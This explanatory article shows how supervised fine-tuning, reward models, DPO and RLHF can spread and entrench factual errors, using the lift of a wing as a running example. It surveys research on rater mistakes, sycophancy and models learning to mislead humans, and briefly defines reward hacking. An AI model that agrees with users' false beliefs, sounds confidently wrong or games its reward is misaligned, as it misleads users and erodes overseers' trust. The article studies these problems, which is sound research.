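# How Alignment Fine-Tuning and RLHF Can Entrench Factual Errors

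## What do fine-tuning and RLHF train a model to do?

A large language model is a program that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or keep to the truth. Alignment fine-tuning is all the training that follows, which aims to make the model helpful, honest and safe. One part is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Another part uses judgements about which of two answers is better. The best-known form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a scoring function to human judgements and then train the model to produce answers that score highly.

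The examples and judgements used in fine-tuning and RLHF come from people, other models or documents, all of which are sometimes wrong. When a convincing false answer goes unnoticed, training can entrench the error by making it more common, more confidently stated, or harder to detect and correct. Training also often removes errors. The outcome depends on what each stage rewards, which can be illustrated with the question of what makes an aeroplane's wing produce lift.

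Two explanations of how a wing produces lift are common. According to the deflection answer, which is sound, the wing turns the oncoming air downward and the air pushes the wing upward in return, with lower pressure above the wing than below it. According to the equal-time answer, which is wrong, the air that parts at the front of the wing has to meet again at the back, so the upper air must travel faster over the longer, curved upper surface, which lowers its pressure. Nothing forces the two streams to meet, and on a lifting wing the upper air reaches the back first.

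### Errors the base model already has

A base model learns from text that contains both the correct answer and the equal-time answer, so it gives both. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives the equal-time answer 40% of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its replies. Later training is meant to select the wanted behaviour from everything the model has absorbed.

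Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none to copy. They treat the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and invalid otherwise. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as the birthdays of obscure people, the classifier has little basis for telling true statements from false ones. If a fifth of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, one should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to models whose probabilities roughly match the text they learned from, which ordinary pretraining tends to produce. It would not apply to a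 model that answered "I don't know" to everything.

A false statement from an assistant therefore does not prove that alignment fine-tuning put it there. It is more useful to compare the same model before and after a given training stage, and there is good evidence of improvement. OpenAI built InstructGPT, the early template for the whole procedure, from the base model GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. That test measures faithfulness to the text, so it would not catch a wrong account of lift that the text already contained. Kalai and colleagues also credit later training with reducing some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but argue that other errors persist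 and may get worse.

### Example answers

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set had about 13,000 training prompts. Training raises the probability the model gives to each word of a demonstration, given the prompt and the words before it.

SFT makes a contractor's answer more likely whether or not it is true. If a contractor remembers the equal-time answer from school and writes it down clearly, the model becomes more likely to give that answer. Developers rely on their contractors mostly knowing better or looking things up.

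Demonstrations are now often written by other language models. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly documented training recipe from Amazon that uses about nine million example conversations from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation. Several of those datasets contained answers from models such as DeepSeek-R1, so the newer model can be trained to reproduce an older model's errors.

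### From preferences to a score

Writing good answers is slow, and comparing them is easier. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, then split each ranking into preference pairs, each made up of two answers and a label for the better one. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

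The usual link between the number and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that one answer beats another:

```
P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ),   where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))
```

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. If 70% of raters prefer the equal-time answer to the deflection answer, its reward should be about 0.85 higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards would not change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has read.

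The formula has a single number for each answer, so it cannot record that a rater chose an answer for its clarity and never checked the physics. The ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. During InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritize helpfulness when criteria conflicted, although in the final evaluations they asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

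### Training against the score

In the last stage the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The aim, in its common form, is to maximize

```
E[ r(x, y) ]  −  (1/λ) · KL( π ‖ π_start )
```

Here, x is a prompt and y is an answer to it. The model being trained is π, represented by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and π_start is the model before this stage, usually after SFT. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, which is the average score of π's answers.

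KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_start. It is the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers the model now gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. Moving the equal-time answer from 40% to 60%, with the deflection answer making up the rest, gives a KL of about 0.08. Moving it to 95% gives about 0.70.

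λ is the optimization pressure. It sets how much of this movement a given gain in reward can justify. With the reward gap of 0.85 from above, the move to 60% raises expected reward by about 0.17 and the move to 95% by about 0.47. At λ = 1 the larger move costs more than it gains, and the smaller one is worth making. At λ = 4 the penalty shrinks to a quarter and the larger move comes out ahead. A high λ thus lets training follow the reward model further, whether or not the reward model is right about wings.

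A reward model is reliable, if at all, on answers like those it learned from. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty keeps the model from straying too far from such answers and from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

Papers differ in what they use β to mean. Rafailov and colleagues use it for the weight on the penalty, so their β is 1/λ and a larger value means less pressure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is a mathematical analysis of why models come to agree with users' false beliefs. It uses β for the pressure, so its β equals λ.

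### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact ideal solution: multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(λr), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this equation gives the reward in terms of the model. Up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, an answer's reward is 1/λ times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the constant drops out, and what remains is a loss that one can compute from the pairs alone. With A the preferred answer and B the rejected one:

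```
loss = −log σ( (1/λ) · [ log( π(A)/π_start(A) ) − log( π(B)/π_start(B) ) ] )
```

Lowering this loss raises the probability of A relative to B, compared with their starting probabilities. The effect is strongest on pairs that the model currently ranks against the label, which is sensible when the label is right. But if raters have marked the equal-time answer as better, training pushes a model that has been moving towards the correct deflection answer more strongly towards the wrong one.

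DPO removes a step from the pipeline but depends on the labels just as much. People also loosely call DPO RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats both as kinds of preference fine-tuning. It is clearer to use "RLHF" only in the narrower sense, for methods with a learned reward and reinforcement learning.

### True quality, rater judgement and learned reward

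An answer can be good in three senses, and much of the argument about RLHF depends on distinguishing them. True quality is whether the answer is correct, rater judgement is whether a rater thinks it is correct, and learned reward is the score the reward model gives it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They note that establishing true quality usually requires experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale, and that the learned reward has the weaknesses of the raters whose judgements it is trained on.

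A rater with three minutes and a vague memory of school physics may prefer the equal-time explanation of lift because it is tidy, matches the old textbook diagram and ends with a familiar principle about pressure. After enough such choices, the reward model could score that explanation 0.85 higher than its rival. The explanation is still false, but the optimization uses only the learned reward.

The learned reward can diverge from true quality for two reasons. First, the reward model may fail to predict its raters' judgments, for example because it scores long answers higher than they would. More comparisons from the same raters should help with that. Second, the raters themselves may be mistaken, for example about lift, and more of their comparisons will only train the reward model to reproduce the mistake more accurately. Reward hacking, which means raising the learned reward without raising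 true quality, can exploit either weakness.

### AI feedback and automatic checks

Current pipelines rely less on human raters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the version that reasons step by step, the developers made preference pairs by taking the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, without anyone comparing the two. This works as long as the large model is better on average, but if it gives the equal-time answer to a question that the small model gets right, the wrong answer is labeled as preferred. For the version that answers directly, the developers added pairs that a GPT model had judged, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study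 of the same models.

The reinforcement-learning stage in Olmo 3 uses several kinds of reward. For math, a program compares the result with a stored answer and returns 1 or 0. Test cases check code. For general conversation, a language model scores the response between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a stored answer. A persuasive tone cannot affect the math check, but it may sway a language model that has no stored answer, much as it may sway a rater who has only three minutes. Ettinger and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which they call common practice, and report that this did not lead to over-optimization. Their algorithm still limits the size of individual updates.

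Chang and colleagues keep a learned reward but save it for the last stage of training. Rufus-Air goes through SFT and six stages of reinforcement learning, on reasoning, code, instructions and tool use, before a final RLHF stage against a publicly available reward model. They put this stage last because a model can exploit a learned reward especially easily, and a late start gives it less time to do so. The stated targets of the stage are concise, helpful and harmless answers, and do not include factual accuracy. It is hard to tell how closely the leading commercial laboratories follow either recipe because, as Chang and colleagues complain, most published accounts leave out the necessary details.

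### Text as the standard of truth

Automatic checking relies less on raters and more on written text, which plays three roles. A demonstration is an example answer that SFT trains the model to reproduce. A reference answer is one that a grader treats as correct when marking the model's answer. A reference corpus is a body of documents, such as Wikipedia or a set of search results, that a checker uses to check individual claims.

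A false text does different damage in each role. If the equal-time answer is a demonstration, the model learns to imitate it. If it is a reference answer, the grader marks the deflection answer wrong, even if the model found it unaided. In a reference corpus, it supports the false claim whenever the checker retrieves that page, and a true claim may count as unsupported because the corpus lacks it. An error can also move from one role to another. For part of the Olmo 3 conversation data, Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract reference answers from an older set of demonstrations, so a mistake in a demonstration could end up in a reference answer used for grading.

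### When an error counts as entrenched

Entrenchment has three parts, and each needs its own measurement. The first is frequency, or how often the model gives the false answer. A rise from 40% to 60% in equal-time answers would count. The second is confidence, which is how sure the model sounds or how high a probability it computes for the claim. Confidence is relevant to calibration, the match between how confident the model is and how often it is right. A model could give the equal-time answer as often as before but stop introducing it with "one common explanation is." The third is resistance to detection or correction. The model might now support the false answer with a worked example, so that a reviewer takes longer to spot the error, or it might defend the answer when a user objects.

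A model can make fewer errors while more of them reach users. For example, the share of its replies that give the equal-time answer might fall from 40% to 20%. If reviewers used to catch most of those errors and now catch almost none, more false answers may reach users than before, even though an accuracy score would show only the improvement.

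## Do human raters prefer convincing answers to accurate ones?

Raters usually give an answer a lower score when they notice that it is wrong. But they often miss errors, and they seem to miss them more often when the answer sounds confident. Training does not penalize the errors they miss, and it may even reward the style that helped hide them.

### How much a factual error costs

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured the perceived quality of answers separately from their errors, whereas a single preference label combines the two judgements. The study used 900 answers to requests to summarize a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest came from the datasets that supplied the requests. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, using whatever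 criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether the answer contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevance, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request.

The researchers then fitted a lasso regression, which predicts the quality score from the error marks and drops any kind of error that adds little to the prediction. Each remaining weight is the expected fall in the score when an answer contains that error. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual mistakes and misstatements of the request also lowered the score, but their weights were much smaller.

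This could mean that raters don't care much about truth or that they failed to notice the errors, and we can't tell which from the regression. Different people scored quality and marked errors, so one group may have spotted an error that the other missed. Annotators also agreed with one another less about facts than about anything else. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.64 for factual mistakes and 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to see. Unreliable error marks predict quality scores poorly even if raters care a great deal about real errors.

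Annotators' error marks also reflected their general opinion of an answer. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less true, and the researchers had told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers. The researchers suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then influences their more specific judgements.

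### Assertive wording and missed errors

To test whether wording affects how many errors people spot, Hosking and colleagues gave the models extra instructions that the annotators could not see. One instruction was to answer authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar, and two more asked for complex or simple language. Because an instruction might also change how many errors a model makes, the three authors checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the annotators and the authors each found a factual error.

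| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors than Hosking and colleagues did in every style, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The two groups also ranked the assertive, ordinary and cautious answers in opposite orders, with crowdworkers marking the most errors in the cautious answers and the researchers the fewest. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers were more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Misstatements of the request followed a similar pattern. The crowdworkers' rate for assertive answers was 2.6%, and the researchers' rate was 19.3%. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

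The authors served as the "experts" in this comparison. They knew what they were looking for and concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. They checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three answers and could easily be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to attribute to chance. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes on such requests. It is unclear whether crowdworkers would catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

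A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each answer was. Quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with language complexity at 0.53. The first correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raises quality scores, since people may perceive a good answer as more assertive. The hidden instructions provide better evidence, because assertive versions scored slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious versions scored lowest. But caution also changed the content. When Hosking and colleagues asked one cautious model for a sloe gin recipe, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin, which a rater has good reason to score lower.

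Hosking and colleagues also offer some evidence that RLHF itself raises assertiveness. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The researchers call this result preliminary. The two models also differ in size, developer and training data, any of which could explain the difference. A proper test would start from the same base model and change only the training method.

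### Expressions of doubt

Raters may be responding less to confident phrases than to the absence of doubtful ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain" and of uncertainty such as "I think" or "maybe". Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When one text in a pair contained either kind of expression and the other contained neither, the plain text tended to be chosen.

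These differences are small, and raters may be partly right to penalize hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed uncertainty. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would therefore be right more often by choosing the more confident answer.

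Hedges are still useful to readers because they show which answers to check. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to difficult questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but on hedged statements only about 10% of the time. So when a model drops its hedges, many readers will stop checking its claims.

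In a longer version of the task, participants answered 50 questions and learned after each whether the assistant had been right. When the confidence of its wording matched its accuracy, they made the right decision in 97% of rounds. Participants who saw five confidently wrong answers near the start still decided correctly only 86% of the time even after the assistant's wording became reliable, compared with 98% for those whose assistant had started with five needlessly hedged answers.

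Zhou and colleagues trace the models' overconfidence to RLHF. In the GPT-3 family, the base and supervised fine-tuned models used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, and the RLHF model did the reverse. This is consistent with training amplifying a small bias in the labels, although other differences between the models could also explain it.

### Answers that agree with the user

An answer can also be convincing because it tells users what they already believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between assistant replies. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate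 how each feature changed the probability that a rater would choose a reply, holding the other features constant.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win, and a reply that doesn't match the user's beliefs can still win by being better in other ways. GPT-4 judged which reply was more truthful, so the analysis would miss an error that neither GPT-4 nor the rater noticed.

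Sharma and colleagues then tested directly whether people prefer truthful corrections to persuasive agreement. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers compared each pair of replies, one that corrected the user and explained why and one that agreed persuasively. To make the false replies as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers had no internet access and did not hold the misconception themselves.

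Human raters tended to choose the correct reply, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 gave the highest probability of being true. Similarly, the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 usually scored a correct reply with an explanation above the false one, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false one higher 45% of the time. When the correct reply had no explanation, that figure rose to 95%. The experiment is a stress test, because ordinary training data rarely contain the most persuasive of several thousand false answers. It is closer to conditions late in training, when a model has learned to produce answers that score well.

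In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) present the most substantial challenge to this line of work. They point out that agreeing with a user is often correct, as when the user says that a wing pushes air downward. They therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. The model matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of a test sample. They applied it to hh-rlhf, votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where visitors compare chatbots), and Community Alignment (a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries).

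In all three datasets, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, though the two replies were most often equally agreeable. As a share of all pairs, the gap was 10.6 percentage points for hh-rlhf, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 for Community Alignment. It was larger for valid factual claims, where agreement is harmless (14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points), and smaller for contested factual claims (9.8, 7.8 and 1.1).

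On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while hh-rlhf raters favoured it by 3.4 and Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support a general claim that raters like flattery, and that the result depends on who the raters are and what instructions they are given. That seems right, and it makes sycophancy a weaker explanation of errors than Sharma and colleagues' misconception test suggests on its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that raters who reward agreement for good reasons can still teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. Agreement also doesn't explain every error, since a user who asks how wings work and has no view of their own can still receive a false explanation.

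### The cost of checking

A rater can see at once whether an answer is clear, complete and confident. To find out whether it is true, the rater has to know the subject or look it up, and annotation jobs seldom allow much time for that. Hosking and colleagues told their error annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and paid them 60 pence for each pair of answers. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than three minutes checking both answers for several kinds of error.

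A small calculation shows how raters who value truth can still produce labels that favour a falsehood. Suppose a share d of raters notice the error and always choose the correct answer. Of the others, a share s prefer the false answer because it reads better. Then

```
P(false answer wins) = (1 − d) · s
```

If 20% of raters notice the error and 87.5% of the rest prefer the tidier equal-time answer, that answer wins 70% of comparisons, the same rate that gave it a reward advantage of 0.85. About 43% of raters would have to notice the error for the correct answer to win half the comparisons. No rater in this example knowingly chooses a falsehood, so asking raters to care more about accuracy would change the result only if it led more of them to check.

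Requiring raters to explain their choices may not make them compare answers more carefully. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has switched the option they picked. Wu asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two AI replies in 20 trials each. In four of these, the next page presented the rejected reply as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants objected in only 9% of the 200 swapped trials.

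Participants did not always defend the rejected reply in the other 91%. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on its content. Another 34.5% described the reply participants had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. One participant had chosen an answer linking Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

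Wu's experiment suggests that a written reason is weak evidence that the rater compared the two replies on their facts. It does not show that people prefer false replies, because Wu left the participants' original choices unchanged. Real annotation platforms also do not swap answers, and they often keep both on the screen. Raters' choices may also depend on their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress could shift these choices, but they have not yet tested this.

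### Time, tools and expertise

Raters judge answers better when they can test them. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The participants could search the web and run code, and all 12 ran code from at least one answer. They preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct on average. Ten named correctness as a main reason for their preferences.

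Even so, the participants failed to recognize 39% of the incorrect answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those preferred answers contained errors. When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed an error, seven pointed to ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations, and six to their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching its errors, but with 12 people and 56 pairs of answers, they could have detected only a strong one. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-3.5, and a separate check of 517 of them found incorrect information in 52%. Newer models are much better at programming, so the study is more useful for understanding how people judge answers than how often chatbots are wrong.

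More recent comparisons of experts with crowdworkers bear on the question only indirectly. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how the two groups judged replies to people in distress. In 48% of the conversations where the experts' median judgement was that a reply was dismissive, at least one crowdworker described it as validating or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Expertise thus seems to make judgements more consistent, at least about empathy.

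Crowdworkers can also see errors that are not there. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors and judged only 45% of the marks correct. These crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. If they are typical, some raters will penalize the deflection answer for a mistake it does not make, and giving raters more time to look for errors might lead them to mark more false errors as well as more real ones.

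Drawing attention to errors seems to help somewhat. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, some annotators marked specific errors and also scored overall quality. Their scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who rated quality alone. The researchers attributed this to priming, in which people who have just looked for errors give them more weight. Some of the difference may arise because the same person supplied both the marks and the score. Even with a checklist reminding them to consider the physics of a wing, raters need to know that physics to judge whether an answer is correct.

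### Adjusting public rankings for style

Public chatbot rankings offer a different way to deal with style, which is to let people vote as they like and correct for it afterwards. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two models and votes for one. The site can turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving one rating R to each model. Style adjustment adds a term for features of the answers, such as length, bold text and lists:

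```
P(A beats B) = σ( R(A) − R(B) + w · [ style(A) − style(B) ] )
```

The weights w come from the votes. If long answers tend to win no matter which model wrote them, length gets a positive weight, and wins by a model that writes long answers count less toward its rating. The rating then estimates how the model would do against another model with the same style.

The features that matter most vary from one set of votes to another. In *RSI Arena (2026)*, which ranks ten models on 795 votes, lists and bold text had larger weights than length, and headings had no effect. In *WorldPM (2025)*, a study of models that predict human preferences, length mattered more than formatting. *What Wins a Vote? (2026)*, an analysis of the French arena compar:IA, shows that the effects of length and formatting are hard to separate. In one set of comparisons, bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds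 of winning after adjusting only for formatting, and 11.0% higher odds after also adjusting for length and language.

Adjusting for style has not clearly brought these votes closer to independent measures of ability. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between human ratings and progress on benchmarks was 0.73 without style adjustment and 0.72 with it. The adjusted ratings still correlated strongly with answer length (0.72, down from 0.78). In the French data, adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's agreement with every capability benchmark and slightly raised its agreement with LMArena's own rankings, but none of these differences was statistically decisive.

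Style and substance overlap. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains something the user needed, and the formula treats both as style. More importantly for factual errors, the formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If the equal-time and deflection answers have the same length and formatting, the adjustment between them is zero, and every vote for the equal-time answer counts in full.

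## How does a rater's mistake become a model's habit?

RLHF makes high-scoring answers more common, along with any traits they tend to share. If raters' mistakes give confident false answers slightly higher scores than hedged true ones, the trained model can end up giving the false answer far more often than raters chose it. Shapira and colleagues developed their theory to explain sycophancy, but most of it applies to any trait of an answer, including false confidence.

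### An illustrative example

In this illustrative example, a model before RLHF answers a question with a confident false answer 30% of the time and a hedged true answer 70% of the time. Raters notice the error in 25% of comparisons and then choose the true answer. When they miss it, they choose the confident answer 80% of the time.

The false answer wins 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of comparisons, so under the Bradley-Terry model its reward is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher than the other answer's.

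Ideally optimized RLHF reweights the two answers by e^(λ × reward), as in the derivation of DPO. With only two answers, it is easier to work with odds, meaning the false answer's probability divided by the true answer's:

```
odds after training = odds before training × e^(λ × reward gap)
                    = (0.3 / 0.7) × 1.5^λ
```

Training applies the raters' 60–40 preference once at λ = 1 and five times at λ = 5. The table shows how often the model then gives the false answer, both for these raters and for more careful ones who catch half the errors.

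| Optimization pressure | Raters catch 25% of errors | Raters catch 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 30% | 30% |
| λ = 1 | 39% | 22% |
| λ = 5 | 76% | 5% |
| λ = 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

The more careful raters choose the false answer in 40% of comparisons, so the true answer now gets the higher reward. Training then removes the error as efficiently as it previously spread it. This is one reason the same procedure can correct some misconceptions and entrench others.

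The effect changes direction when raters catch 37.5% of errors, because the false answer then wins exactly half its comparisons. Near that point, small differences in detection have large effects. At λ = 5, a detection rate of 35% raises the false answer's share from 30% to 39%, while a rate of 40% lowers it to 22%. Detection rates below 37.5% are plausible for confident answers, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study noticed few of the errors in assertive answers.

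### Which traits spread

A real model can answer a question in countless ways, with a different reward for each. Shapira and colleagues therefore consider any trait g, such as whether an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and calculate how RLHF changes its average value. With λ in place of the paper's β, their result is

```
change in average g = Cov( g, e^(λr) ) / Z
```

Here r is an answer's reward and Z is the average of e^(λr). Both Z and the covariance are calculated over the answers the model gives before RLHF. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to have larger values of e^(λr). A trait therefore spreads when it is more common among the model's existing high-reward answers than among its answers overall. This can happen even if nobody rewards the trait deliberately and the trait isn't why those answers score well.

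For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, with a starting share p, the formula becomes

```
change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z
```

where m₁ is the average of e^(λr) over answers with the trait and m₀ is the average over answers without it. In the example at λ = 1, this gives 0.21 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.15, or about 0.09, which is the rise from 30% to 39%.

When optimization is weak, an even simpler condition is enough. For small λ, e^(λr) is close to 1 + λr, so the change in share is approximately

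```
λ · p(1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)
```

A developer can predict which way a trait will drift at first by having the model write answers with and without the trait and comparing their average scores.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model gives the false answer half the time and approaches zero when it almost always or almost never does. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when a model gives the correct answer with high confidence regardless of what the user believes. The misconceptions most at risk of amplification are those on which the training text is divided.

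However, this protection weakens as λ grows, because m₁ keeps increasing while p(1 − p) stays the same. Suppose the model in the example had given the false answer only 2% of the time. That answer's share would rise to 3% at λ = 1, 13% at λ = 5 and 54% at λ = 10. In this theory, only an answer with a starting probability of zero cannot be amplified.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an answer with the trait and one without it can create a gap. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and there are enough of them, the average gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the answer with the trait. In the example, this is again ln(1.5).

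Actual choices will not fit the formula perfectly, but a strong enough bias still produces a reward gap when the misfit is small. Suppose all the win rates, both the raters' own and those the reward model predicts, lie between 20% and 80%. Then an average bias of 0.405 is certain to produce a reward gap in the same direction if the predictions are off by less than about 6.5 percentage points on average.

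The paper also conjectures, but does not test, that the bias will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. Someone who holds a misconception may be more likely to ask a question that assumes it and then to prefer the answer that confirms it.

A near-certain loss affects average log-odds more than several narrow wins do. Suppose nine in ten of the false answers are polished and beat the true answer 60% of the time, while the rest are crude and win only 1% of the time. False answers still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than the true answer's. Based on this average gap, we would expect RLHF to make false answers rarer.

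That prediction holds only for λ below about 0.1. At λ = 1, training has removed almost all the crude errors that raters could spot, but the total share of false answers has risen from 30% to 37% because subtler errors have become more common. A reviewer would find these harder to catch.

Strong optimization can also favor true answers. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which answers with the unwanted trait have the higher average reward, but a few answers without it have exceptionally high scores. Once λ is large enough, the model favors those few answers. Inferring the effect of strong optimization from average scores or from a lightly trained model is therefore risky.

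### Tests of the theory

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using questions from trivia and misconception benchmarks. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user asked whether the model was sure of its previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

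Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correcting answers scored higher on the rest. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones did no better.

The researchers next tested whether these gaps predict behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This selection depends only on the order of the scores, not the size of the gap. In the two-answer example, the highest-scoring of four answers is false unless all four are true, so the reward model picks the false answer 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. With eight answers, this rises to 94%.

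As the theory predicts, sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The researchers had measured the gaps on text from a different language model, so the result shows that the gaps carry over from one model's answers to another's. It is weaker evidence about training, because they used the same kind of reward score to sort the prompts and to select the answers.

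Shapira and colleagues compared a public SFT model with a PPO-trained version of it and found the PPO version more sycophantic. This is consistent with the theory even though most prompts favoured correction, because prompts with large gaps on which the model is undecided have more influence on the average. But a single pair of models cannot show how sycophancy changes as λ rises.

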